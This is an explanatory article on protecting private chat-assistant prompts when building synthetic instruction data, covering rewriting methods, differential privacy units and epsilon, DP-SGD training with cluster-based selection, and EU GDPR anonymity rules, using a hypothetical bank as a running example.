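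AURA worked about as well with two open models (27 and 35 billion parameters) as with GPT-4.1, so a company could do the rewriting on its own servers. The first step is harder to keep in-house because the agent's web searches are based on the private text. When a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, replaced that step, attackers identified between 3 and 14 speakers.

### When the guarantee covers only one step

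Some rewriting methods add noise and report an epsilon, but the guarantee may cover only part of the process. Reporting an epsilon still makes them look as strong as a fully private method. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes one such method, RPSG, and tests it on Reddit posts about financial hardship and on medical abstracts.

RPSG starts from a private text and masks obvious identifiers. A summarizing model writes several shortened versions, and the program keeps the five closest to the original in meaning and mood. It scores each of the five from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the version with the highest noisy score. A language model expands that version into a realistic passage and then rephrases it. Finally, the program deletes the passages most similar to the private texts and those that a small model predicts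 too easily, then masks identifiers again.

The noise affects only which of the five summaries the program picks. Suppose all five summaries of the manager's prompt mention chemotherapy. Even if the program picked one completely at random, the output would still mention it. Without that prompt in the log, the summary would almost certainly not exist, and differential privacy doesn't allow one prompt to make that much difference.

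At ε = 1, the choice is already close to random, because the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 while the scores differ by at most 1. Lowering ε would make the choice more random but would not change the contents of the five summaries.

The similarity filter near the end leaves a second gap because it compares the new passages with the private texts without adding noise. Ganev and De Cristofaro exploited the same kind of gap in their attack on synthetic tables.

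Ma and Rajtmajer formally claim less than a reader might infer from their headline numbers. In their appendix, they claim differential privacy only for the step that selects a candidate, not for the finished text. Their proof assumes that ε is at most 1, but their experiments include ε = 2 and ε = 4. The proof also treats the five noisy scores as if only one of them could change by 1. If all five can, the standard calculation requires √5 (about 2.2) times as much noise. Yet they describe their comparison of RPSG with two other methods as "under matched privacy guarantees", although those methods' guarantees cover every use of the private text.

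The main privacy results come from runs with ε = ∞, which means no noise was added. In those runs, membership inference attacks had AUCs fairly close to 0.5. For Reddit posts rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, three attacks scored 0.52, 0.59 and 0.44. The same attacks scored 0.54, 0.67 and 0.40 with noise at ε = 4, and 0.65, 0.54 and 0.48 at ε = 1. Adding noise therefore brought no consistent improvement.

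The filter for predictable text brought the three attacks' scores close to 0.5. Before it ran, they scored 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. A score of 0 is as bad as a score of 1, because an attacker can reverse every guess. However, these attacks measure how predictable a text is, and the filter deletes text by much the same measure. Ma and Rajtmajer also set different filter thresholds for each model and note that small changes to them can affect the attack results. A score near 0.5 therefore shows that the filter defeats these three attacks, but a different kind of attack might still succeed.

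Ma and Rajtmajer also report that a detector found personal data in only 0.5% to 1.2% of the synthetic samples, again without noise. RPSG had already masked identifiers in that text, so a low count was likely. The detector also doesn't count a life story as personal data. In the example they print, the rewritten Reddit post kept the writer's family relationships, a child's diagnosis and the fact that the family was a month behind on rent. The researchers present this as a sign that the synthetic text captures the original's meaning well, but the person who wrote the post might see it as a leak.

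When a supplier's documents state an epsilon, readers can ask which steps use the real prompts and whether the guarantee covers each one. In RPSG, the masking, summaries, scoring and similarity filter all use the private text, but the stated guarantee covers only the selection made after scoring.

### Blocking words while the model writes

A company can also give a generator real texts as examples and block it from writing the sensitive words those texts contain. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* tests this on European court cases in which experts had marked every identifier.

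The generator receives three real cases, each preceded by a list of its names, places, dates and other identifiers. It then receives a fourth list, of invented identifiers, and writes a new case to go with it. The earlier lists show the model where such details belong, so it tends to use the invented ones. The program also sets the probability of the real identifiers to zero as the model writes. This is practical because the model sees only three real cases at a time, so there are few words to block.

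When the researchers gave a small model three cases without any lists, half of its outputs repeated at least one real identifier. The measured rate fell to 3.3% with the lists and to zero with both the lists and blocking.

These results depend on knowing which identifiers to block. When software rather than experts marked the identifiers, 0.8% of outputs leaked one despite the blocking. The researchers note that in this setting the model sometimes wrote little or nothing, which lowers the leak rate of the unblocked version and makes the benefit of blocking hard to judge. On clinical notes, 1.2% of outputs leaked an identifier even though the researchers knew which ones to block.

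Spelling causes some of the leaks. A language model can build the same word from different tokens, so "Northgate", "NORTHGATE" and "north gate" may have no tokens in common. The researchers blocked several versions of each word but couldn't anticipate all of them. Blocking more versions can also block ordinary words, since a bank with employees called Will and Mark would stop its generator from using "will" and "mark", which are both very common. In the court cases, blocking lowered the synthetic text's MAUVE score from 0.78 to 0.66. MAUVE measures how closely synthetic text matches real text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

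Blocking also doesn't protect the sentences around the names. The blocked outputs still shared long sequences of words with the examples, with a ROUGE-L of 0.36, compared with 0.43 without protection. A fine-tuned generator copied far less, scoring about 0.10 to 0.13, but 2.6% to 3.9% of its outputs contained a real identifier. If the manager's prompt were one of the three examples, blocking would keep out "Dana Whitlock", but the generator could still write about an invented colleague who needs Friday off for chemotherapy, or describe the merger partner as "our largest competitor in Leeds".

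### When rewriting is a reasonable choice

Rewriting makes sense when only a small, known group will have access to the synthetic instructions and the customized model, and when one missed detail would be embarrassing but not disastrous. It is also an option when the log is too small for differential privacy to produce usable text. It is a poor choice for a dataset that the bank will publish or a model that other banks will use, because the bank couldn't withdraw a secret it later found in either one.

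To get a full privacy guarantee as well, the bank can train the generator on the rewrites with differential privacy. If the rewriter handles each prompt separately, removing one prompt from the log removes only one rewrite, so this training protects the original prompts as strongly as the rewrites. Any detail that the rewriter removed can't leak.

Without that second step, the bank should withhold prompts about the merger before rewriting starts, since a model can't reliably disguise a secret it has no way to recognize. The instruction should name the kinds of detail that matter at the bank, such as illnesses, prices and deals, because a general request to change rare details would miss the common ones. The rewriter should be the strongest model the bank can run itself or use under a contract that covers confidential text.

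The bank also has to check individual rewrites for failures. A second model can try to guess the facts in the seed prompt from each rewrite, and reject the rewrite if the guesses are right. The bank should keep the results of these checks away from anyone who receives the data, because Ganev and De Cristofaro's attack relied on repeated access to such results. The original prompts must stay out of the training set. Any canaries should appear as often as the bank's everyday secrets and look like them, because a made-up drug name would be too easy a test.

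## Choosing whom a differential privacy guarantee covers and how strongly

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can change the output, even if nobody has noticed that the unit is sensitive. Before training with it, the bank has to decide whether that unit is one prompt, all of one employee's prompts, or everything from one customer. Two suppliers can both report an epsilon of 3 when one protects only individual prompts and the other protects everything from a customer.

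*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Near and Darais, 2023), gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee for single purchases hides whether this customer bought one latte more or fewer, but it doesn't hide that they buy a great many. Near and Darais think the choice of which unit to protect matters, in many ways, more to real-world privacy than epsilon does. NIST published the final version under the same title (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

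For the bank, the choice looks like this.

| Protected unit | Units in the log | Units that mention the illness | Units that mention the merger | Units that quote the price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 50,000 | 1 | 6 | 3,000 |
| One person | 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 400 |
| One customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A secret is safest when it appears in only one unit, so larger units protect more secrets. But they also leave the bank with fewer units to train on, and private training needs many, because the noise has to hide any one unit without hiding what the units have in common.

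### When several prompts share a secret

Yu and colleagues protect one prompt, which covers the manager's request about chemotherapy. To find out what the same guarantee does for the merger, imagine removing the six merger prompts from the log one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, plus δ. After two removals, the definition gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε)

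where D″ is the log without those two prompts. For k prompts, epsilon becomes kε and delta becomes at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. This rule is called group privacy.

Yu and colleagues' stronger setting has ε = 2.91 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a single prompt. Under the group privacy formula, two prompts that share a secret get a guarantee of about (5.8, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), and four get about (11.6, 0.012). With six, ε is 17.5 and δ is about 6. Because δ is an allowance on a probability, a value above 1 permits any outcome, so the formula gives no guarantee for the secret. Summing the six δ terms exactly, instead of using the formula's upper bound, still gives 1.1.

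The merger may still have some protection, because the formula uses only the two published numbers and not the way the noise was added. Suppose the bank had added Gaussian noise once, with just enough to meet that guarantee. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate could then detect a single prompt at most about 4% of the time, and the six merger prompts together about 91%. Real training adds noise over many steps, so these figures are only a rough guide. Near and Darais advise publishing the original noise parameters along with epsilon and delta, which lets outsiders do such calculations.

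### Protecting a person

Near and Darais call the person an excellent default unit of privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues give a reason that applies well to the bank. Someone who uses a banking assistant repeatedly may mention the same account number each time, and a guarantee that covers each prompt separately may not stop a model from memorizing the number.

The bank can get a guarantee for each person by capping how many prompts each one contributes and applying the group formula. With a cap of two, Yu and colleagues' setting would give every employee a guarantee of about (5.8, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). But the bank would keep at most 4,000 of its 50,000 prompts, while Yu and colleagues trained on 180,000. A cap of ten would keep up to 20,000 prompts, but giving each person an epsilon of 6 would require a much stronger guarantee for each prompt, with an epsilon of about 0.6 and a delta more than 2,000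 times smaller than the delta for each person.

Training can instead treat all of a person's prompts as one contribution, limit its effect and add noise scaled to that limit. This avoids the loose conversion, but the bank then has 2,000 contributions instead of 50,000, so the same noise can be up to 25 times as large relative to what the model learns from.

Ponomareva and colleagues' 2026 survey gives the rule of thumb that fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. The bank has that many prompts but far fewer employees. A consumer app with 100,000 users could probably protect each person, while the bank may have to protect only each prompt, with a low cap and the merger prompts withheld. Some methods support both a strong claim for each prompt and a weaker one for each person, and the bank should publish both if it can.

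A log usually identifies accounts rather than people. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of a taxi passenger who opens a new account for every ride and so gets little more than protection for single rides. If the bank guarantees an epsilon of 1 per account, an employee with two accounts would have an effective epsilon of 2.

Some organizations set the guarantee for most users and accept weaker protection for the rest. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a release that promises a certain level of protection to 99% of users and gives the most active 1% less. At the bank, that 1% would be 20 people. If another 2,000 employees got access and hardly used it, the 1% would grow to 40, and 20 more active users would lose the promised level even though their own use hadn't changed.

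The bank also has to choose whether the guarantee covers the people who write prompts or the people mentioned in them. Dana Whitlock didn't write the prompt about her chemotherapy. If five colleagues each mention it, a guarantee that covers each writer's prompts gives her illness only the weaker protection of a group of five. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a similar problem with emails, where a guarantee for senders may not protect secrets in messages that a person only received. One remedy is to count an email towards everyone who sent or received it. Prompts have no list of recipients, so the bank would have to find the people mentioned in the text, and its name detector would miss some of them.

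### Why the price list gets through

Even a strong guarantee for each employee barely protects the price list. An epsilon of 1 for one employee becomes an epsilon of 400 for the group of 400 who quoted the list. If any one employee's prompts were removed, the generator would still learn the prices from the other 399.

The same property allows the generator to learn the pattern of redundancy questions. The bank wants its generator to learn what many employees have in common, such as how they ask about mortgages, but differential privacy does not distinguish these shared habits from a secret that many employees share.

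This matters most if a provider trains one model on prompts from 50 banks and offers it to all of them. The guarantee then needs to treat each bank as a single unit, so that removing all of one bank's prompts would barely change the model. But 50 units are far too few for differentially private training. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss the same problem for hospitals and other businesses, and doubt that many projects could find tens of thousands of them.

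The realistic alternative is to build a separate generator, synthetic dataset and customized model for each bank. Each bank can then choose a guarantee for its own staff, but a small bank with few prompts can't benefit from the other banks' data.

### How to read an epsilon

If delta is negligible, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's estimate of the odds that a prompt was in the log by at most e^ε. For an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a secret was in the log, the table gives the highest probability they could justify after seeing the output.

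| Epsilon for one unit | Secret in one unit | Secret in three units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 2.91 | 16% | 98% |
| 5.98 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 97% | Almost 100% |

If the bank's guarantee covers each person individually, the last column applies to the merger, because three people wrote about it. These are worst-case limits, like the earlier ones on membership inference.

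Near and Darais say that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many deployed systems use values between 1 and 20, but that values near the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below 10 reasonable. Judging by the table, that seems lenient, at least as a limit on what an attacker could learn. The evidence for using a value such as 8 comes mainly from attack tests.

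An epsilon also means little without its delta. In one of Near and Darais's examples, the same procedure with the same noise has an epsilon of 1.45 if delta is 10⁻² and 4.39 if delta is 10⁻²⁰, so the first guarantee looks three times as strong. If the bank protects people rather than prompts, it has to compare delta with 1/2,000 instead of 1/50,000.

Suppliers can also differ in how they compare the two logs. Most remove one unit, but some replace it with another unit. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the replacement version about twice as strong at the same epsilon.

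Retraining on the same prompts raises their total epsilon. If the bank trains a new generator every quarter on the whole log, a prompt used in four runs at 2.91 has a total epsilon of up to 11.6, though more careful accounting would lower this somewhat. If each run uses only that quarter's prompts, every prompt stays at 2.91, but an employee who writes all year, for example about a merger that takes that long to negotiate, is still exposed four times. Near and Darais warn that limits that reset each day or month don't protect activities that continue past the reset.

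### A dataset generated at an epsilon of 8

In *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, Maurya and Priyanshu (2025) tested a dataset of synthetic financial documents. The dataset's makers had fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on public filings by US companies from 2023 and 2024, and reported an epsilon of 8 with one document as the unit of privacy.

Maurya and Priyanshu searched the synthetic text for names, email addresses, organizations, places and phone numbers. They also sorted the documents into groups and found eight, although the original data had only three types of document. They found sequences, including distinctive phrases, dates and transactions, that seemed linkable to outside sources such as company websites. Their slides also describe membership inference and planted canaries, but give no success rates for either.

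This is weak evidence of a leak. The eight groups may just be eight subjects. Phi-3-mini could have been trained on the filings, or news about them, before the private fine-tuning, and some matches could be coincidences like those Amin and colleagues measured with held-out records. The presentation opens with an invented scenario in which researchers find real customers' names in a private dataset. Maurya and Priyanshu also tested a version from before 2025, and the dataset's makers have since updated its description.

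The unit of protection, a single document, is a bigger concern than anything they found. A listed US company normally files one annual and three quarterly reports a year, plus notices of major events. Two years of these filings would put at least eight of the company's documents in the training data, and an epsilon of 8 for one document would become 64 or more for the company. A buyer who wanted to know whether a particular company was in the data would get no useful assurance from the stated guarantee.

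### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the prompts that went through the private procedure. If the generator was built from an earlier assistant, the new epsilon doesn't cover the prompts used to train that assistant.

Choices made during development can also reveal something about the prompts. Private training needs a lot of tuning, such as adjusting the learning rate and the limit on each unit's effect. If engineers train 20 generators on the log and keep the one whose output looks most like real prompts, that choice depends on the prompts, and the epsilon for that run doesn't account for the other 19. They can tune the settings on public chat data instead, or count every trial towards the total epsilon.

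Staff with access can still read the log, and Near and Darais say that a breach of the raw data would nullify the guarantee. Other uses of the log need their own protection. If the bank publishes an exact count of questions about redundancy at each office, adding noise to the synthetic instructions doesn't protect that count. Mistakes in the code can also make the stated epsilon wrong, so Near and Darais recommend well-tested libraries over custom implementations.

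### What a provider can promise

Differential privacy doesn't support a vendor's claim that its software makes re-identification impossible, an example NIST gives. A provider that used Yu and colleagues' stronger setting could truthfully say that seeing the synthetic instructions can raise anyone's odds that a particular prompt was in the log by at most a factor of about 18, apart from an allowance of 5 in 10 million.

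It should add how many prompts each person contributed, how that affects their guarantee, and whether the figure includes earlier runs and trial runs. It should also say who can still read the log and which model the generator started from. It can't promise that the synthetic instructions contain no personal data, or that facts known to many employees will stay secret. If a customer asks about its price list, the provider should say that it keeps the list out of other customers' models by not training those models on that customer's prompts.

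### The European test for anonymity

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts anonymous information, so providers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. Ponomareva and colleagues write that synthetic data can be treated as fully anonymous if it is generated with suitable privacy settings and has passed audits. European regulators are more cautious, at least about models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together, sets out a test for whether a model is anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

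A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of queries revealing it, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including after an unintended release of the model. They decide case by case, and the EDPB expects most claims of anonymity to need a thorough examination.

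The opinion lists differential privacy among the methods regulators should consider, but it sets no epsilon and says that no item on its list is conclusive. Passing a test against known attacks counts only as evidence that the model resists those attacks. Regulators may also expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. At the bank, however, employees are the people most likely to recognize Dana Whitlock.

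The legal test applies to people, so an epsilon for single prompts doesn't show that the test is met. The test also covers Dana, even though she never used the assistant. A low average leak rate isn't enough, since the likelihood of a leak must be insignificant for each person. The price list isn't personal data, so the test doesn't cover it, and the bank would have to protect it through its contract with the provider.

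The EDPB's opinion clearly covers the generator if it was trained on real prompts, and probably covers the customized model if its synthetic instructions still contain personal data. A company that can't document its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB wants the documentation to show the threat model, the protections at each stage, and who ran which tests with what results. If a bank buys its model from a provider and the model retains personal data, the bank has its own duty to check that the provider didn't develop it unlawfully.

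The EU may change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included a narrower definition of personal data. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

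They do support a new article that would let companies process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many providers already rely on this basis, though its legality is disputed. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The article would make training on prompts easier to justify, but it wouldn't make the resulting model anonymous.

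### When someone asks for deletion

Suppose Dana asks the bank to delete her data. The bank must remove the manager's prompt from the log unless it has a good reason to keep it. Whether her request also covers the synthetic instructions, the generator and the customized model depends on whether they still contain her personal data. The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to operating a truly anonymous model, even if the company developed it unlawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, her rights still apply to it. The EDPB adds that people can object to processing based on a legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds.

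Differential privacy with a small epsilon gives the bank a reasonable argument for keeping the derived data, because the same synthetic instructions would have been almost as likely without the manager's prompt. The argument is much weaker at an epsilon of 8, or if several colleagues wrote about her. It doesn't justify keeping an instruction that names her, which the bank should delete.

The bank should search the finished instructions for the name in her request rather than compare them with the deleted prompt, because the guarantee wouldn't cover that comparison. Removing the prompt's influence from trained weights is harder, and the only sure way is to retrain without it. If the bank records which prompts went into each generator and which models used its output, it can find everything affected and leave the prompt out of the next run.

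## Training a differentially private generator of instructions

Yu and colleagues published a two-stage procedure in 2024. A company first fine-tunes a language model on its real prompts with differential privacy and samples far more synthetic instructions than it needs. It then keeps a subset whose mix of subjects matches that of the real prompts. Later methods change one stage or the other.

### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

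Yu and colleagues started from LLaMA 13B, an open model whose original training data predates the chat log they used. They added 13.1 million LoRA weights to its attention layers and trained these weights to predict real instructions without their answers.

In ordinary training, the optimizer computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction to move the weights in to make that example more probable. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and takes a step. An unusual prompt can have a very long gradient and leave a clear mark on the weights. DP-SGD prevents this by replacing the average with

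ḡ = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

Here B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for prompt i, and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than the limit C to length C. If C is 0.5, a gradient of length 2 shrinks to a quarter of its length. The last term is random noise, drawn separately for each weight, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Removing the manager's prompt from a batch changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

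Plain DP-SGD moves the weights by a fixed multiple of ḡ. Yu and colleagues used DP-Adam, which gives ḡ to the Adam optimizer instead. Adam keeps running averages of ḡ and its square, and uses them to set the size of each weight's step. Because Adam uses only ḡ, which is already noisy, these calculations are post-processing and cause no additional privacy loss.

The length of the noise in ḡ is about σC√d/B, where d is the number of trained weights. For their stronger guarantee, Yu and colleagues used σ = 1.11, C = 0.5 and B = 4,096, which gives about 0.49. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 0.5, so the noise can be as long as the signal. The model still learns because the noise is new at every step and mostly cancels out, while the gradients continue to point in similar directions. Training all 13 billion weights would raise the noise to about 15. Keeping LoRA but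 using a batch of 64, as the researchers did without privacy, would raise it to about 31. This helps explain why small adapters and very large batches suit private training. Private training is also slower than ordinary training because the program needs a separate gradient for every prompt.

The researchers trained the generator for ten passes over 180,000 prompts, or about 440 steps, and then sampled a million instructions from it. When they made the sampling less random than the default, the output resembled real prompts much less.

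The canary test found little sign that the private generators had memorized their training data. Without differential privacy, the best-predicted canary among those inserted 10 or 100 times ranked first among 10,000 variants of the same text. Given the opening words of these four canaries, the non-private model completed all of them with the secret, while the private generators completed none. At the stronger privacy setting, the better-predicted of the two canaries inserted 100 times ranked 806th, and chance alone would produce a rank at least that high about 15% of the time. The test used only two canaries at each level of repetition, so it could easily miss a modest leak.

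### Selecting instructions that match the log

The mix of subjects in the million instructions differs slightly from the mix in the real prompts, and the difference grows as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. Some of the instructions are also nonsense. The second stage uses a vote to correct the mix of subjects.

A program converts the synthetic instructions into embeddings and sorts them by meaning into 1,000 clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. It then assigns each real prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre and counts the prompts in each cluster. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count and divides by the number of real prompts to get each cluster's target share. It draws synthetic instructions at random from each cluster to fill that share, and takes none from a cluster whose noisy count is below zero.

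In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the cluster with the most votes contained requests for Python code, while the one with the fewest contained garbled Thai, a bare "##" and a line of Chinese, even though all the training prompts were supposed to be in English.

The clustering adds no privacy loss because it uses only the synthetic instructions, which already have a privacy guarantee. If the bank clustered its real prompts instead, the cluster centres would depend on them, and the bank would have to add noise to the centres too. The vote uses the real prompts, but adding or removing one prompt changes only one count, by 1. If the chemotherapy prompt is the only one to vote for a cluster, the noise of 10 hides that vote.

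### Adding up the privacy cost

Every training step reveals a little about the prompts in its batch. With Gaussian noise, T releases with a noise multiplier of σ reveal as much as a single release with a multiplier of σ/√T.

Each prompt is used about ten times during training. At Yu and colleagues' weaker privacy setting, the noise multiplier σ is 0.81. If an attacker knew which steps used a given prompt, ten uses would amount to one release with a noise multiplier of about 0.26, and epsilon would be about 26. The actual epsilon is much lower, at 5.94, because the batches are random and the attacker doesn't know which steps used the prompt. The calculation of 5.94 assumes that each prompt enters each batch independently, with probability B/N for a log of N prompts. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order. These programs need a different calculation, and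 their true epsilon may be higher.

Yu and colleagues calculated the total privacy loss with a privacy accountant, software that tracks the full range of possible losses over all the training steps and gives a tighter limit than simple formulas do.

The vote happens once, with a noise multiplier of 10. On its own, it has an epsilon of about 0.41 at the same delta. Adding that to 5.94 would give 6.35, but this overstates the cost because the costs of Gaussian releases combine through their squares:

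1/σ²(total) = 1/σ²(training) + 1/σ²(vote)

The whole training run reveals about as much as one release with a noise multiplier of 0.864. Combining that with the vote's multiplier of 10 gives 0.861, so the total epsilon rises only from 5.94 to 5.98, or from 2.86 to 2.91 at the stronger privacy setting. As a general guide, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using about nine-tenths of the total epsilon for fine-tuning and the rest for selection. Here, fine-tuning gets an even larger share.

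### Why the answers need no further protection

Writing answers to the synthetic instructions is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee. Yu and colleagues paid GPT-3.5-Turbo's provider about $80 per 100,000 instructions answered. A bank that lets its answering model search internal documents would lose part of this protection, because the price list could reappear in the answers.

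The alternative is to train the customized model with differential privacy on real prompts and their answers. Annotators would still see the real prompts, and the noise would also have to protect the answers, which are usually much longer than the prompts. Yu and colleagues suspect that having to protect these longer answers is why this approach produced a worse model than their synthetic instructions did.

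### What changes for a smaller log

More clusters describe the mix of subjects in finer detail, but each gets fewer votes. With 180,000 prompts and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster gets 180 votes against noise of 10. Yu and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,000 clusters. As the number rose, the selected text at first matched the real prompts better, but then the match stopped improving or got worse.

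With 1,000 clusters, the bank's 50,000 prompts would give each cluster only 50 votes on average, so noise of 10 would typically shift a cluster's share by a fifth. Using about 280 clusters would restore the original ratio of votes to noise. Noise also gives a cluster with no real votes about four on average, once negative counts are set to zero. If 300 of the 1,000 clusters were nonsense, they would make up about 2.4% of the bank's selection, compared with 0.7% of a selection based on 180,000 prompts.

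The table shows how the bank could get the same guarantee, with an epsilon of 2.91, by scaling down the batch and the clusters. The last row assumes that the bank's generator would be as far from the real mix as Yu and colleagues' was.

| | Yu and colleagues | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts | 180,000 | 50,000 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,138 |
| Training steps | 439 | 439 |
| Length of the noise in the average gradient | 0.49 | 1.77 |
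| Clusters | 1,000 | 280 |
| Average votes per cluster | 180 | 179 |
| Samples needed to select a set as large as the log | 743,000 | 206,000 |

The vote is easy to adapt to a smaller log, but the training is not, because the noise in each step would be 3.6 times as large relative to the prompts' gradients. Changing the number of clusters would not reduce that ratio.

The bank may also have fewer usable prompts than it thinks. Yu and colleagues had about 500,000 English prompts after removing inappropriate ones. Removing duplicates, near-duplicates and some mass-produced requests about the chemical industry left about 200,000. At that rate, the bank would keep only 20,000, though its staff probably repeat themselves less than visitors to a public website who put the same question to several models.

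Removing near-duplicates happens to help protect the price list. Yu and colleagues' rule keeps only the first of any prompts that share a run of ten words. If the bank's 3,000 price-list prompts all quoted the same line, only one would remain, and the guarantee for a single prompt would then cover that line. The rule would not remove prompts that quoted different lines. It also complicates the guarantee, which applies to the cleaned data. Removing one prompt from the raw log could bring back several that the rule had dropped as its near-duplicates, and the cleaned data would then differ by more than one prompt.

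The vote also has to change if the guarantee is to cover each person. An employee with 25 prompts on one subject could shift a count by 25. Giving that employee the same protection the original method gives a single prompt would take noise of 250, more than the average count. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a better option, shrinking each person's votes so that their squares add up to 1. Someone with three votes for one cluster and four for another would contribute 0.6 and 0.8, and noise of 10 would then be enough.

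However, this leaves far fewer votes. If all 2,000 employees wrote 25 prompts each, their votes would range from a total of 2,000 if each person kept to one subject to 10,000 if each person's prompts were all on different subjects. That would support only about 11 to 56 clusters. The training stage would also have to clip each person's combined gradient.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

The selection stops if a cluster has too few instructions to fill its share. To select 180,000 instructions, Yu and colleagues needed about 574,000 samples at the weaker setting and 743,000 at the stronger one. The most underrepresented cluster was therefore about three to four times as common in the noisy target as in the generator's output. When they used only 500,000 samples with the larger numbers of clusters, they had to select some instructions more than once, and the match with real prompts got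 worse.

Generating more samples takes more computing time but uses none of the privacy budget. If the selection stops, the bank should keep the old cluster centres and noisy counts and sort the new samples into the existing clusters. Clustering again would require a new vote, which would use more of the privacy budget.

Clipping tends to make the synthetic instructions too short. A prompt's loss is a sum over its tokens, so long prompts tend to have larger gradients, which are clipped more. Yu and colleagues tried clipping limits from 0.01 to 1.0, and the lower ones produced noticeably shorter text. Higher limits give long prompts more influence but add more noise, and they settled on 0.5. They also found that averaging the loss over tokens, which is common in ordinary training, made the output short regardless of the limit. At the bank, the prompts most likely to be affected are those with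 pasted documents, which may be among the assistant's hardest tasks.

Splitting a long prompt into separate training examples would avoid some of this, but the program would then clip each piece's gradient separately, so the stated epsilon would apply to each piece rather than to the whole prompt.

The published epsilon also doesn't include the privacy loss from choosing the training settings, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge but call modest. They picked the settings whose output best matched the real prompts, then repeated the search using FLAN, a public collection of instructions, as if it were the private data. The second search chose the same settings except for a clipping limit of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The clipping limit is the setting that affects length, so a public collection with prompts about as long as the company's own might give a better limit.

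A small dataset weakens both stages. Ponomareva and colleagues advise against private fine-tuning with fewer than 5,000 examples and prefer to use it with more than 10,000. A retest by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* suggests the selection stage can make results worse when data is scarce. They used two generators with roughly 100 million weights each, trained a small model on the output, and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word of real text.

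With 180,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, selection made the results worse for one generator and better for the other, by less than a percentage point in each case. With 17,940 everyday conversations, it lowered accuracy by up to 3.9 points for the first generator. For the second, it made almost no difference at epsilons of 4 and 2 and made the results worse at 1. These generators were about a hundredth the size of Yu and colleagues', so the retest doesn't show that selection fails with a stronger one. But a bank with a small log has reason to check whether selection helps before relying on it.

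### Choosing the subjects before writing

Tan and colleagues' own method, CTCL, first assigns each private text to one of 1,300 topics derived from Wikipedia and adds noise to the topic counts. It then fine-tunes a generator, with differential privacy, to write a text from its topic's ten keywords. Finally, it generates texts on each topic in proportion to the noisy counts, so it doesn't have to discard most of its output and no cluster can run out of texts.

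CTCL's generator has only 140 million weights, and Tan and colleagues first trained it on 430 million public documents paired with descriptions. On the Chatbot Arena prompts at an epsilon of 1, its text led to 19.2% next-word accuracy, compared with 16.0% for the better of the two ordinary small generators. Text from a generator with 1.5 billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA led to 22.8%. CTCL therefore makes sense for a company that can't afford to fine-tune a larger model.

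Fixed topics can fit a company's work badly, though. Wikipedia is unlikely to have a topic for rearranging a branch's rota. If the log is small, many of the 1,300 counts will also be near zero, and the noise will be much larger than the counts. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) replaces the topic with several attributes chosen for the dataset. For the bank, these might be the task, product, tone and length.

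A language model fills in the attributes for each real text, and a differentially private method for tables produces synthetic rows with similar combinations of attributes. A privately fine-tuned generator then writes a text for each synthetic row. On scientific abstracts and patient notes, the resulting text was closer to the originals than text from CTCL or plain private fine-tuning.

Noise made the generator worse at following the attributes it was given, so Hu and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching them. They also trained it on the best of several attempts, to keep the text realistic. The method's main drawback for the bank is that a capable language model has to read every real prompt to fill in the attributes. Hu and colleagues used a hosted Google model for most of their experiments, but an open model with 32 billion parameters also worked.

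### Training on scores instead of text

All these methods put real prompts into the training program, which some companies' rules forbid. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator without showing it any private text. The generator writes from public instructions, such as a request for a conversation about health in an inquisitive tone. A separate program inside the company's secure system scores each output by its average similarity to the private texts and adds noise to the score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

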